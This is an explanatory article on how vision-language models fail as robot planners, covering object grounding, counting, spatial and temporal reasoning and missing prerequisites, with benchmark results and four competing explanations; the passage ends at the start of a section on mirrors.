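# How vision-language models fail as planners for robots: objects, counting, space, time and prerequisites

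## How a model turns a video into a plan, and how the plan is tested

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes text and images or video frames as input and produces text. Roboticists use VLMs as planners. A person shows the model a scene and states a goal in everyday language, and the model returns a list of steps for a robot. A separate controller turns each step into movement. A VLM used this way is called an embodied planner because it acts through a body, either a real or a simulated robot.

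The plans tend to read well, but many fail when a robot tries to follow them. A plan may include an object that is only a reflection, count one mug twice, or leave out the step of opening a door. Researchers disagree about the cause, but part of it may be how the video is processed before the model produces any text.

### From video to a list of steps

A VLM receives a video as still frames that software has picked from it, usually at even intervals. A vision encoder, a network that turns pictures into numbers, cuts the frames into small patches and computes features for them. A smaller network then converts the features into visual tokens, which are the same kind of vectors that represent pieces of words in a language model. The visual tokens and the tokens of the instruction and question form one sequence, which the language model continues with its answer. *Static or Dynamic* (2025) describes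 this as the common pipeline and gives the length of the visual part as T × H × W, where T is the number of time steps and H and W are the height and width of the feature grid at each step.

That product grows quickly, so engineers limit it. Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token and adds timestamps as text, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). In the experiments in *From Overhead to Memory* (2026), the same model received two frames per second, up to 768 frames, and each pair of frames shared at most 196 visual tokens. At that rate, 768 frames cover about six and a half minutes of video. The 196 tokens have to represent everything visible in one second of a kitchen video, so a mug that fills a hundredth of the picture gets about two of them.

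Google's Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens*. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* lists a default of 70 tokens per frame. With fixed sampling, an event that begins and ends between two frames does not appear in the input. A newer mode lets the model move along the timeline and load only the frames it needs. TechDevNotes (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, recorded this mode in September 2026.

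The prompt usually also lists the commands the robot accepts, such as "pick up" and "place", and the model outputs a sequence of those commands.

### The planner and the controller

A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes images and an instruction, but it outputs robot movements. *VLA-OS* (2025) traces the term to RT-2, a VLM trained to output actions as text tokens. Given "load every dirty mug", an embodied planner might return "put the blue mug in the rack", and a VLA would turn that step into motions of the arm and gripper.

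Many robots use a VLM as the planner and a VLA as the controller. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, write this division as two conditional probabilities. The planner, π_VLM(l | o, I), chooses a subgoal l in words from the observations o and the task instruction I. The controller, π_VLA(a | o, l), chooses a movement a from the current image and that subgoal. The controller runs until a stopping rule returns control to the planner. The rule may be a timer, a detector that checks whether the subgoal is complete, or a duration the planner estimated in advance. The team explains the split by noting that VLAs train mainly on short stretches of movement and that training a VLM on robot actions often damages its ability to reason. The system in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) follows this pattern, with one model for reasoning about the scene and a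 VLA for the motion.

The border between planning and low-level control is not sharp. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes planners that output a sketched trajectory or a series of waypoints instead of words. In *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the Grid Robotics group distinguishes three ways a planner can control a robot's body: it can call a ready-made skill, send a target position directly to the low-level control, or write a program that performs the skill. One robot may use all three in a single task.

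In practice, the layers differ in speed. By the group's figures, low-level body control runs at roughly 50 to 1,000 cycles per second and movement skills at about 5 to 200, while a frontier model may need several seconds to tens of seconds for one decision. The image the model used to decide is therefore already old when the robot moves.

### When a plan can be carried out

Classical planning research supplies an exact definition of a workable plan. A state is a set of facts, such as "the door is shut". Each action a has prerequisites pre(a), the facts that must hold before it, and effects: facts that it adds, add(a), and facts that it removes, del(a). Carrying out a in state s gives the new state

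s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

A plan a₁, …, aₙ that begins in state s₀ is executable if each action's prerequisites hold in the state just before it, that is, if pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every i. It succeeds if it is executable and the final state sₙ contains every fact in the goal.

Take a robot with one gripper and the task "load every dirty mug into the dishwasher and start it". The video supplies three frames. Frame 1 shows mugs A and B, and a reflection of A in the oven door. Frame 2 shows B and C, and frame 3 shows C and D. All four mugs are dirty. The dishwasher is shut, and no frame shows its inside. A simple model of the available actions looks like this:

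| Action | Prerequisites | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Open the dishwasher | door shut, gripper empty | door open |
| Pick up a mug | mug on the counter, gripper empty | mug in the gripper |
| Put the mug in the rack | mug in the gripper, door open, room in the rack | mug in the rack, gripper empty |
| Shut the dishwasher | door open, gripper empty | door shut |
| Start the dishwasher | door shut, gripper empty | machine running |

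If the rack has room, the shortest successful plan has eleven steps: open the door, pick up and put away each of four mugs, shut the door, and press start. If the robot picks up mug A before opening the door, it can't execute step two because its gripper is full. A plan that leaves out mug D but is otherwise correct can be executed to the end, but it still fails because that mug stays on the counter.

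The facts in the definition are facts about the kitchen, whatever description of it the model has formed from three frames. Whether the rack has room is one of them, and the video does not settle it. A plan can go wrong here in six ways:

- Object grounding, linking a word to the right thing in the scene: the robot reaches for the reflection of A in the oven door.
- Counting: two mugs in each of three frames become six mugs.
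- Spatial navigation: the plan places D "on the left", which stops being true once the robot has turned round.
- Temporal ordering: the robot starts the machine and then fetches D.
- Ignored prerequisites: the plan puts A in the rack and never opens the door.
- Objects out of sight: the plan assumes an empty rack, and the rack is full of clean plates.

### From planners without images to planners with them

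The language-model planners of early 2022 worked from text alone. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) prompted models such as GPT-3 for step-by-step plans for 88 household tasks and tried the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated home with 42 basic actions. People judged correctness, meaning whether the steps would complete the task. A plan counted as executable if the simulator could parse every step and no step broke a prerequisite, such as opening the fridge before taking out milk. The largest GPT-3 model scored 78% on correctness, above the 70% for plans that people had written through a restrictive interface, but only 8% on executability.

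Missing prerequisites do not explain all of that gap. A step like "microwave the chocolate milk" failed because the simulator had no such command. The team replaced each step, as the model produced it, with the most similar of 47,522 permitted ones, and chose a prompt example closer to the task. Executability rose to 73%, and correctness fell to 66%. The model still received no information about the particular home. The team also assumed that a plan refers to only one object of each kind, which ruled out tasks such as stacking two plates.

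Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, brought the robot's surroundings in by a side door. For each skill in the robot's repertoire, their system SayCan multiplies two probabilities:

score = p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ).

Here p(ℓ | i) is the language model's probability that the skill described by ℓ is the right next step for instruction i, and p(c | s, ℓ) is a learned estimate that the skill will succeed from the current state s. The robot runs the skill with the highest score, adds it to the prompt and repeats. The success estimate is a soft check on prerequisites, since "pick up the apple" scores low when the camera shows no apple. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters accepted 84% of the plans and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In a real kitchen, these rates were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimates, raters accepted 67% of the plans in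 the mock kitchen.

SayCan's language model received no image. It scored each skill from the instruction and the earlier steps, and camera images affected the choice only through the separate success estimate. *Look Before You Leap* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced ViLa, a system that gives the camera image and the goal directly to GPT-4V, a VLM from OpenAI, and obtains a complete plan. The robot executes only the first step, takes a new picture and queries the model again. In one task, the robot had to bring an empty plate, but the only plate available had an apple and a banana on it. ViLa's plan moved the fruit first. SayCan, whose object detector had registered all three objects but not how they were arranged, went straight for the plate.

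Over eight such tasks, with ten trials each, ViLa succeeded 80% of the time and SayCan 13%. SayCan ran on Llama 2 in this experiment, so the two systems also differed in their language model. However, a simulated test in the same paper indicates that the images made most of the difference. On unfamiliar rearrangement tasks, GPT-4 without images succeeded 15% to 22% of the time, about the same as Llama 2, while ViLa succeeded 81% to 82% of the time.

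### Three kinds of test

Since then researchers have tested planners by asking questions about images, by scoring written plans, and by letting the plans run.

For the mug task, a question about images might be how many mugs the three frames show. The correct answer is four, and no robot has to move to check it. *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) is a test of this kind. It has 699 items in 16 subtasks, in three groups: spatial cognition (259 items), temporal reasoning (210) and multi-step planning (230). Each item contains 1 to 16 images, and about two thirds of the items contain more than one. Several subtasks closely resemble the mug task, including telling real objects from mirror images, counting objects that recur across frames, and ordering actions by their prerequisites.

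The team wrote 2,580 questions and discarded almost three quarters of them, most often because the images were not enough to determine the answer or the question was ambiguous. Of the remaining questions, 183 are multiple choice and 516 are open-ended. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, marks the responses against a reference answer and, for 486 questions, a note on which other answers to accept. In a sample of 200 responses, its marks all agreed with those of human checkers.

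Feng and colleagues tested 28 VLMs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of them, along with the score expected from guessing. These six have the highest overall scores among the models mentioned by size or maker below.

| Model | Spatial cognition | Temporal reasoning | Multi-step planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 66.4 | 78.1 | 81.7 | 75.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.5 | 78.6 | 63.5 | 70.2 |
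| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.4 | 69.5 | 73.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48.7 | 65.2 | 74.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.0 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 55.9 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 42.5 | 49.1 | 63.5 | 51.4 |
| Guessing | 10.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 6.5 |

Spatial questions are the hardest group for five of these six models. Extra reasoning also helps least on these questions. In ten models with an optional "thinking" mode, switching it on added an average of 31.1 percentage points in multi-step planning and 15.2 in spatial cognition. Within a family, larger models score higher. Qwen3.5 scores 20.2% with 2 billion parameters and 55.9% with 27 billion.

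The scores don't cover the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or long plans. The reference plans have one to ten steps, so the eleven-step mug plan would be longer than any of them.

People or software can score a written plan by judging the whole list of steps. For SayCan, two of three human raters had to accept a plan. But human judges can miss flaws, and Huang and colleagues found that theirs sometimes passed plans that lacked common-sense steps. Software can instead measure how much a plan overlaps with one that a person wrote. The same team found that even two human plans for the same task never scored above 0.489 out of 1, so a low score is weak evidence that a plan would fail.

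The strictest method applies the definition above and checks every prerequisite in turn. This requires a full list of the facts in the scene, which is available in a simulator but not in ordinary footage. The method is therefore hard to use with benchmarks built from real video, such as the one in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), which uses first-person recordings of people working in kitchens and elsewhere.

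In a closed-loop run, the robot or simulator executes an action and the model receives the result before it chooses again. In *Using Vision Language Models as Closed-Loop Symbolic Planners for Robotic Applications*, Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) call a planner open-loop if it plans only once and closed-loop if it plans at least once more from updated information. A closed-loop planner's control horizon is the number of actions executed between one plan and the next, which is one for ViLa. In their pick-and-place trials, Wang and colleagues record separately whether every object ended up in its place and whether the plan followed the rules about order, and they count a task as complete only when both hold.

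A closed-loop score depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the set of prompts, memory, tools, action commands and checks that engineers place around a model to let it act. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that published success rates for GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 robot tasks, range from 22% to 85% depending on the harness and the test rules. To narrow down the source of a failure, the Grid Robotics group suggests giving the model the same observations again, outside the run, and checking whether it makes the same choice. Many of these tests also pause the simulated world while the model computes, the group points out, but a real kitchen keeps changing during that time.

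## Four views of where the fault lies

If a VLM's plan for the mug task has the robot load six mugs, researchers could explain the mistake in four ways. The model may have misperceived the mugs. It may have read each frame correctly but failed to combine the frames into one representation of the kitchen. It may have continued a familiar text about dishwashers and made little use of the images. Or the test may be at fault, for instance because the prompt didn't make clear that the three frames show the same counter. The right fix depends on the cause, since a better vision encoder will not help a model that lacks a memory, and neither a better encoder nor a memory will help if the scoring is wrong.

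### Perception: the evidence is lost or wrongly combined

The language model inside a VLM receives the image only as visual tokens. If two different scenes produce nearly the same tokens, the planner has almost no information to distinguish them, however well it reasons.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for such scenes. At the time, most open VLMs used the image encoder from CLIP, a network that learns by matching images to captions. Captions rarely mention which way a dog is facing, so an encoder can match them well without recording it. The team collected pairs of pictures that CLIP encoded almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction) but that DINOv2, a vision network that learns from images alone, encoded quite differently (below 0.6). They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as whether the dog faces left or right. A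 model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures, which happens a quarter of the time by guessing. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Of the VLMs, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing.

The poor answers could have other causes, but two further results suggest that the encoder is at fault. The team sorted the questions into nine kinds of visual detail, including orientation, quantity and viewpoint. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two open models built on CLIP, tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP itself, with correlations above 0.7. Mixing DINOv2 features into a LLaVA model also improved its answers, although too large a share of these features made it worse at following instructions. Larger CLIP models and more training data helped with only two of the nine kinds. The team chose the pairs because they confuse CLIP, so the scores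 do not show how often these failures occur in ordinary footage. The VLMs tested date from 2023.

The encoder can also preserve visual evidence that the model then attaches to the wrong object. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) attributes many VLM errors to the binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science about how a system that registers colours and shapes keeps track of which colour goes with which shape.

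A simplified model shows the difficulty. Let one set of units represent colour and another represent shape, and let every object add its features to a common total. A red square and a blue circle give

v(red) + v(square) + v(blue) + v(circle).

A blue square and a red circle give exactly the same sum. All four features are there, but the pairing is gone.

A system could avoid the confusion by reserving a separate unit for every combination, such as "red square" or "red circle". But with 15 colours and 15 shapes it would need 225 units instead of 30, and nothing it learned about red squares would carry over to red circles. Campbell and colleagues call the shared scheme compositional and the dedicated one conjunctive. They argue that VLMs make binding errors because they have learned compositional codes, which also let them generalise.

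A real VLM's visual tokens also carry positions, which the sum above leaves out. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that VLMs use position as an index to tie an object's features together, and traced binding errors to failures of this indexing.

If interference is the cause, errors should depend on how many features the objects share as well as on how many objects there are. Campbell and colleagues tested this by asking four VLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to find a target among 4 to 50 other shapes. The models reliably found a green circle among red circles, however many there were. For a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects grew.

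The team also had the models describe whole scenes and counted the "feature triplets" in each scene. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. The models made more errors on scenes with more triplets. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle can lead a model to report a yellow X. Similarly, a blue mug, a blue bowl and a white bowl on a kitchen counter may lead a robot to look for a white mug. Dividing a crowded picture so that GPT-4V received pairs of objects in separate images raised its accuracy at listing all their features from 85% to 100%.

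*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing the internal codes of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the two schemes. The codes correlated at 0.93 with the pattern that a compositional scheme would produce and at 0.63 with the conjunctive one. During a search, the model's attention went mostly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. After the team fine-tuned the model to write down each object's coordinates in turn before answering, attention to the distractors fell sharply and the binding errors disappeared on the search task. This is good evidence of a cause, though it comes from a small model and artificial scenes of coloured letters.

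Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dive into the Scene* that VLMs can fail as robot planners because they attend to the wrong parts of a scene. In one example, a VLM has to name the colour of the block in the robot's gripper. The block is green, but the model attends to a yellow block elsewhere. Their method has the VLM inspect the scene region by region, then dims and blurs everything irrelevant before the model decides what to do. They report gains of 10% to 15% on simulated manipulation tasks. The method also adds several rounds of reasoning, which may account for some of the gains.

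### State tracking: no lasting record of the scene or the body

Defenders of the state-tracking view grant that models misread pictures, but they place the main fault after recognition. An agent that moves about needs a record that it keeps up to date. Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, a test of household planning, write this as

Mₜ₊₁ = ψ(Mₜ, oₜ₊₁, aₜ).

Mₜ is the agent's record at step t, oₜ₊₁ is the new observation, aₜ is the action just taken, and ψ is the rule that merges them. A standard VLM has no separate M, so it has to work out the state of the scene from the frames again for every answer. The tokens don't mark mug B in frame 1 and mug B in frame 2 as the same object.

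A model can therefore describe each frame correctly and still be wrong about the kitchen as a whole. In the mug video, it may correctly report two mugs in each of three frames, but it will reach the correct total of four only if it recognises B and C when they reappear. Actions create the same difficulty, because frame 1 still shows a shut dishwasher after the robot has opened it, and the planner has to give its own action more weight than that picture.

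Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) reached this view in *Thinking in Space* by questioning models about video tours of rooms, a test they named VSI-Bench. They concluded that a model forms "a series of local world models" instead of the single global one it needs. In one example, the model had to say which way a person walking from the door to the bed must turn to face the window. The correct answer was left. The model answered "right" because it followed the movement of the camera, which had panned right from the bed to the window, instead of the layout of the room.

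Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HumanCLAW*, extend the argument to the agent's own body. Their VLMs steered a simulated human through houses and usually recognised the target once it was in view, but often failed to detect that they had already reached it or that an obstacle was blocking the simulated human's legs. Li and colleagues say the models lack "embodied self-awareness". They acknowledge as a limitation that the models received camera images and a text history, but no signals from touch or from the joints. The failures may therefore be partly due to information that the interface never supplied.

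### Language priors: the next word in place of the next state

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text. With images in the input, it estimates

p(wₖ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₖ, images),

where the w are tokens. A planner needs a different prediction, the next state of the world given the current state and an action:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The classical rule for updating a state covers the special case in which the outcome is certain. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* argues that embodied planners predict text well and that researchers mistake this for predicting states.

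The two predictions agree much of the time, because descriptions of housework mostly follow the order of the work. They differ where writers leave out steps. Given the instruction "Put the mugs in the dishwasher and start it", a person will open the door first, but a model that continues text the way people write it may omit that step and still produce a plan that reads well.

The paper's example is a basket of mixed laundry. A fluent plan includes collecting the clothes, loading the washer and starting the cycle, but not checking the pockets, separating colours that might run or taking out delicate fabrics. Each step is plausible, but the plan could have been written for almost any basket.

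This view also has to explain successes, since the usual routine is often the right one. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for that by comparing two ways of using the same VLMs. In direct planning, the VLM chooses the actions. In the question-based method, the VLM only answers yes-or-no questions about the image, such as whether the robot is holding a bowl, and a classical planner computes the steps from the answers. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about putting coloured blocks into a given arrangement, the question-based method solved 46% of the tasks and direct planning solved 9%. In a simulated household, direct planning did better, solving 34% of the tasks compared with 5% for the question-based method.

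Merler and colleagues hypothesise that direct planners fall back on expectations learned from text when the view is ambiguous. Text supplies many expectations about households but not about a pile of coloured blocks, which has no usual arrangement. Another likely cause of the reversal is that the household robot cannot see everything at once, which seriously handicaps a method that depends on answering questions about the current image.

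A control experiment in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* complicates the view further. With the images removed and the questions unchanged, models scored 22% to 26% on the benchmark's four-choice tasks, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-5.6-sol's overall score fell from 37.0 to 20.1. If the models had mainly been reciting routines, removing the images should have lowered their scores much less.

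The benchmark's designers wrote its wrong options carefully, so the result partly reflects questions that can't be answered from habit. The result is also consistent with a narrower version of the view, in which models rely on expectations from text when the visual evidence is weak or the scene departs from the routine.

### Measurement: the score belongs to more than the model

Those who hold the measurement view argue that a planner's score depends on the question, the prompt, the action commands and the judge as well as the model, and that researchers too readily attribute it to the model alone. Scores come out too high when a question's wording gives away the answer without the images, and too low when a planner picks a sensible action for which the simulator has no command, as happened with "microwave the chocolate milk" in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. Lim and colleagues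 tried to avoid the second problem in PRISM by restricting agents to 21 actions and checking each one against the state of the simulator.

The choice of judge can change a model's score by several points. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, three language models marked the same answers using the same rules, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers received 36.4, 38.0 or 44.2 out of 100, depending on the judge. GPT-5.6-sol and Seed2.1 Pro, a ByteDance model, each ranked above the other when it was the judge, though Seed2.1 Pro's lead was only a tenth of a point.

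The action interface can matter far more. The harness in HumanCLAW includes a verifier, a second check that can replace a proposed action if, for example, the body is about to stop short of the target. When Li and colleagues removed it, the share of runs in which Gemma-4-31B reached the target fell from 27% to 2%. If the verifier does some of the deciding, the 27% is the combined system's score, not Gemma's alone.

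A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) takes visual puzzles that researchers use to measure abstract reasoning and splits the work into two stages. A VLM first describes each image in writing, and a model then solves the puzzle using the descriptions. The VLM describes each image separately, because comparing the images would already solve part of the puzzle. The paper argues that perception is a bottleneck in such tests. A low score for "planning" could likewise come from misread images.

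The measurement view is limited. Better scoring can change what a researcher concludes from a failed run, but a robot that tries to put a mug in a closed dishwasher will still fail.

### What each view predicts

The four views lead to different expectations about what a controlled change will do:

| View | Where the fault lies | What should happen if the view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | In the visual tokens, or in how the model combines them | Errors vanish when a correct written description replaces the images |
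| State tracking | In the record of the scene and the body over time | Answers about single frames are right, and answers that combine frames are wrong |
| Language priors | In expectations learned from text | Errors lean towards the usual case, and unusual scenes fail worst |
| Measurement | In the questions, judges, prompts or action commands | Scores move with the interface while the model stays the same |

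The perception test can confuse errors in perceiving individual frames with errors in combining them. If a researcher replaces the mug video with the sentence "there are four dirty mugs on the counter" and the model then plans correctly, it may have failed on the video for either reason. To separate the two, the researcher has to describe each frame on its own and let the model work out which mugs appear in more than one.

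Lim and colleagues ran a version of this test. In their main experiments, the planner receives a correct list of the objects visible at each step instead of an image. On a subset of 45 tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 74% of the time with these lists. When a VLM produced the lists from the camera image, success fell to 62%. Randomly deleting 40% of the objects from the correct lists did slightly less harm, lowering success to 64%. The team's explanation is that the VLM's mistakes are systematic, so it can repeat the same one, whereas random deletions vary. Perception errors therefore lowered success by 12 percentage points, or about five tasks. About a quarter of the runs failed even with correct lists, so perception cannot be the whole explanation.

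Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, turned the idea into a general measurement. They start from the set F of questions that a model gets wrong and make two changes separately. In one, a stronger model describes the image without knowing the question, and the original model tries again with this description. P is the set of errors that this repairs. In the other, the original model writes the description and a stronger model answers from it. R is the set of errors repaired this way. The two fractions

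|P| / |F| and |R| / |F|

show how much better perception and better reasoning could each recover. They need not add up to 1, because either change may repair the same error and some errors survive both.

Across four VLMs and 17 benchmarks, whether better perception or better reasoning corrected more errors depended on both the model and the benchmark. On MME, a general test of image understanding, better reasoning corrected more errors for two Qwen models, while better perception corrected far more for Gemma-3-27B. On MathVista, which researchers usually regard as a reasoning test, better perception corrected more errors for all four models. These benchmarks do not involve robots, and the division into perception and reasoning does not separate out memory or expectations from text. Still, the results count against any single explanation for all VLMs.

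Sorting failures by what the model says is less informative. *VLAN* (2026), a study of accessible navigation, records whether a model names the right obstacle and whether its predicted route succeeds. Llama-3.2-11B named the obstacle correctly in 21% of runs. Its route succeeded in about a fifth of those runs and about a quarter of the others, so naming the obstacle correctly gave no visible advantage. *VLAN* cautions that a correct name followed by a failed route does not prove a planning fault, because the model may know what the obstacle is but misjudge where it is.

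Many researchers therefore combine the views. PRISM has separate probes for perception, memory and planning, and Merler and colleagues distinguish errors in reading the image from inconsistencies in the plan. A single error can also have more than one cause. If the visual tokens do not make clear whether the dishwasher is empty, the language model may supply the usual answer, and both the perception view and the language-prior view would be partly right. Different failures may also have different causes. Mistaking a reflection for a mug looks like a perceptual error, but a model that correctly reports a shut door and then plans to put a mug through it has some other problem.

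## Object grounding: finding the thing the plan names

To carry out "pick up the mug", a robot needs a location for "the mug", usually a box or a point in the camera image. Some VLMs output the location together with the step. Others write the step only in words, and a separate grounding model, trained to find what a phrase describes, supplies the location. Both designs can produce a sensible plan and still send the gripper to the wrong place.

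### Four kinds of grounding error

In the mug task, the robot could go wrong in any of these ways:

- Wrong instance: the next step concerns mug C, but the robot picks up B.
- Vague reference: the plan contains "pick up the mug" four times and never indicates which mug.
- Absent object: the plan includes a tray that the kitchen doesn't have, or the robot reaches for the reflection of A as if a fifth mug stood behind the oven door.
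- Wrong part: the robot finds the dishwasher but presses the middle of the door instead of the start button.

A vague reference does not always fail. If the robot takes a new picture after loading each mug, "pick up the mug" can work four times, because the loaded mugs are no longer on the counter. But if the system looks up all four locations in the first picture, it may return the same mug every time.

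Sometimes the person's instruction is vague. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) calls an instruction ambiguous if the robot has to make a hazardous guess or ask for clarification. "The cup" is ambiguous when the scene contains several cups. "Deal with the cup" is ambiguous even when there is only one, because it could mean setting the cup upright, moving it or throwing it away. *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026) tests models on this problem in two ways. In one test, a model has to classify an instruction as ambiguous or not from the robot's own view. In the other, a grounding model has to find the object with and without the preceding conversation.

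The plan's format can also make a step ambiguous. ViLa and similar planners output steps such as "pick(blue_cube)", and a vision module then looks for an object of that class. If two identical blue cubes are on the table, the label fits both. The planner in *ProAct-VLM* (2026) receives an image with a number drawn on each object, so a step can refer to one particular cube. It outperformed every baseline, including one that told objects apart by their coordinates.

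A robot can fail to find an object in plain view because the plan and the object detector use different words for it. In an example from *RePlan-Bot* (2026), the plan names a cup but the detector has registered a mug, so the robot keeps searching as if the object were absent. A language model then checks the plan against the list of detected objects and changes "cup" to "mug".

### Pointing at objects and their parts

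The best models of 2025 could already recognise most household objects on a crowded table. *From Grounding to Manipulation* (Sui, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this using images with a number on each object. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82%. GroundingDINO, a specialist detector common in robot systems, scored 37% to 41% and kept labelling a screwdriver as a marker. Instructions that identify an object by its relation to another, such as "the cup in front of the screwdriver", remained difficult.

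Choosing a number is easier than pointing, because the numbers already mark where the objects are. *Point-It-Out* (2025) leaves the numbers out and has models mark the location themselves. Its roughly 600 questions use images of homes, kitchens, roads and robot workspaces, and come in three stages:

- Locating an object from a description, such as "the non-empty mug", or a part of one, such as a drawer handle.
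- Working out where to act, for example where to push to close a drawer. The question may not mention the object or part at all.
- Drawing a path across the image that a robot arm could follow to complete a task.

For the 501 questions in the first two stages, people outlined the correct region by hand. The score compares the model's box with that outline:

s = IoU(predicted box, outline) / IoU(tightest box, outline).

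Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. A rectangle cannot fit an irregular shape exactly, so the formula divides by the best score a rectangle could achieve. Many paths can be right, so human raters and a language model scored answers to the 100 path questions from 1 to 5.

The benchmark covers 14 models. RoboRefer, Molmo, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all trained to locate things in images, led the first two stages, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every model did worse at working out where to act than at locating an object from a description. The models were particularly weak at locating parts of objects, where even Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo scored below 0.5. Molmo was the best at finding the spot that an action requires, but still scored below 0.4 on that task.

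Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL then did badly at drawing paths, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost 4 out of 5, so pointing well is not enough for planning a movement. The prompts for Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo also state that the object always exists, so the scores don't measure how the models handle absent objects.

Pointing has improved a great deal since then, at least on computer screens. In *PointerBench* (2026), a test of precise pointing at screen elements, GPT-5 succeeded 23.0% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 77.7%, Claude Opus 5 81.1% and Claude Fable 5 83.2%. These results show that a general-purpose VLM can output precise coordinates, but they may not carry over to a cluttered kitchen, because screens are flat and sharp.

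The same results list Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.2%. The scoring used the Gemini models' raw outputs without converting them to a common coordinate frame, so the figure probably reflects a format mismatch more than poor vision. This supports the measurement view, because if a robot's engineers made the same mistake, the robot would miss nearly everything and people would blame the model.

### Planning the step and its location together

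Microsoft's announcement of the *GroundedPlanBench* benchmark includes a plan with two of the four errors. The instruction was to throw all the paper cups into a bin. The planner described the cups in words that did not tell them apart, and it added a step, "place inside the cabinet", that was not in the instruction.

*Spatially Grounded Long-Horizon Task Planning in the Wild* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,009 tasks in 308 real scenes from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. The model receives one image and an instruction, and may use four actions: grasp, place, open and close. It must draw a box around the object for each grasp, open or close action, and mark a point for each place action. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the human annotator's box is at least 0.5, and a point counts if it falls inside the annotated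 target area. A task succeeds only if every action and every location is correct.

The instructions are either explicit ("put a spoon on the white plate") or implicit ("tidy up the table"). Short tasks have 1 to 4 actions and long ones 9 to 26. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| System | Short, explicit | Long, explicit | Short, implicit | Long, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
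| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.2 | 42.7 | 57.1 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with a separate grounding model | 41.8 | 8.4 | 31.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.9 | 14.0 | 23.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B after extra training | 58.8 | 25.9 | 36.3 | 12.9 |

The two GPT-5.2 rows differ in which model found the locations. GPT-5.2 completed 3.4% of the short explicit tasks when it had to supply the locations itself, and 41.8% when it wrote the steps in words and Embodied-R1, a model trained to point, found the locations. GPT-5.2 can therefore choose the right steps in at least 40% of these tasks, and many of its failures when working alone came from the locations.

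Using a separate grounding model creates another problem, because the planner can specify which object to use only in words. For the instruction "Put four napkins on the couch", Qwen3-VL-4B wrote "napkin on the table" in each step, and Embodied-R1 chose the same napkin all four times. GPT-5.2 used more specific phrases, such as "top-left napkin" and "upper-center napkin", but Embodied-R1 still chose the same napkin every time. GPT-5.2's plan was fairly clear to a human reader, so the grounding model was partly responsible for the failure.

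Numbering the objects worked in *ProAct-VLM* but did not help here. Qwen3-VL-4B completed 39.5% of short explicit tasks when it gave locations directly and 14.7% when it chose among numbered marks. Jung and colleagues suspect that the marks overlap and clutter the image in busy real scenes. The small model may also have struggled with the marks.

With explicit instructions, Gemini-3-Flash got about the same share of individual actions right in short tasks (73.1%) and long ones (75.1%). Its completion rate was lower on long tasks mainly because they have more steps where it can make an error. With implicit instructions, the share of correct actions also fell, from 67.2% in short tasks to 55.9% in long ones. Some of that decline may come from the scoring, which accepts the annotated actions in different orders but no other solution, even though there are many reasonable ways to do a task like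 tidying a table.

The extra training in the last row of the table used about 43,000 plans with locations, which the team extracted automatically from videos of robots. This training raised Qwen3-VL-32B's success rate on ten tasks with a real robot arm from 10% to 70%. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the size of the gain suggests that training on steps and locations together can correct much of the problem.

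### Mirrors as a controlled test

A mirror shows a convincing image of an object in a place where the robot cannot grasp anything. Researchers can add or remove the mirror without changing the task, which makes it a useful way to test whether a model mistakes an absent object for a real one.

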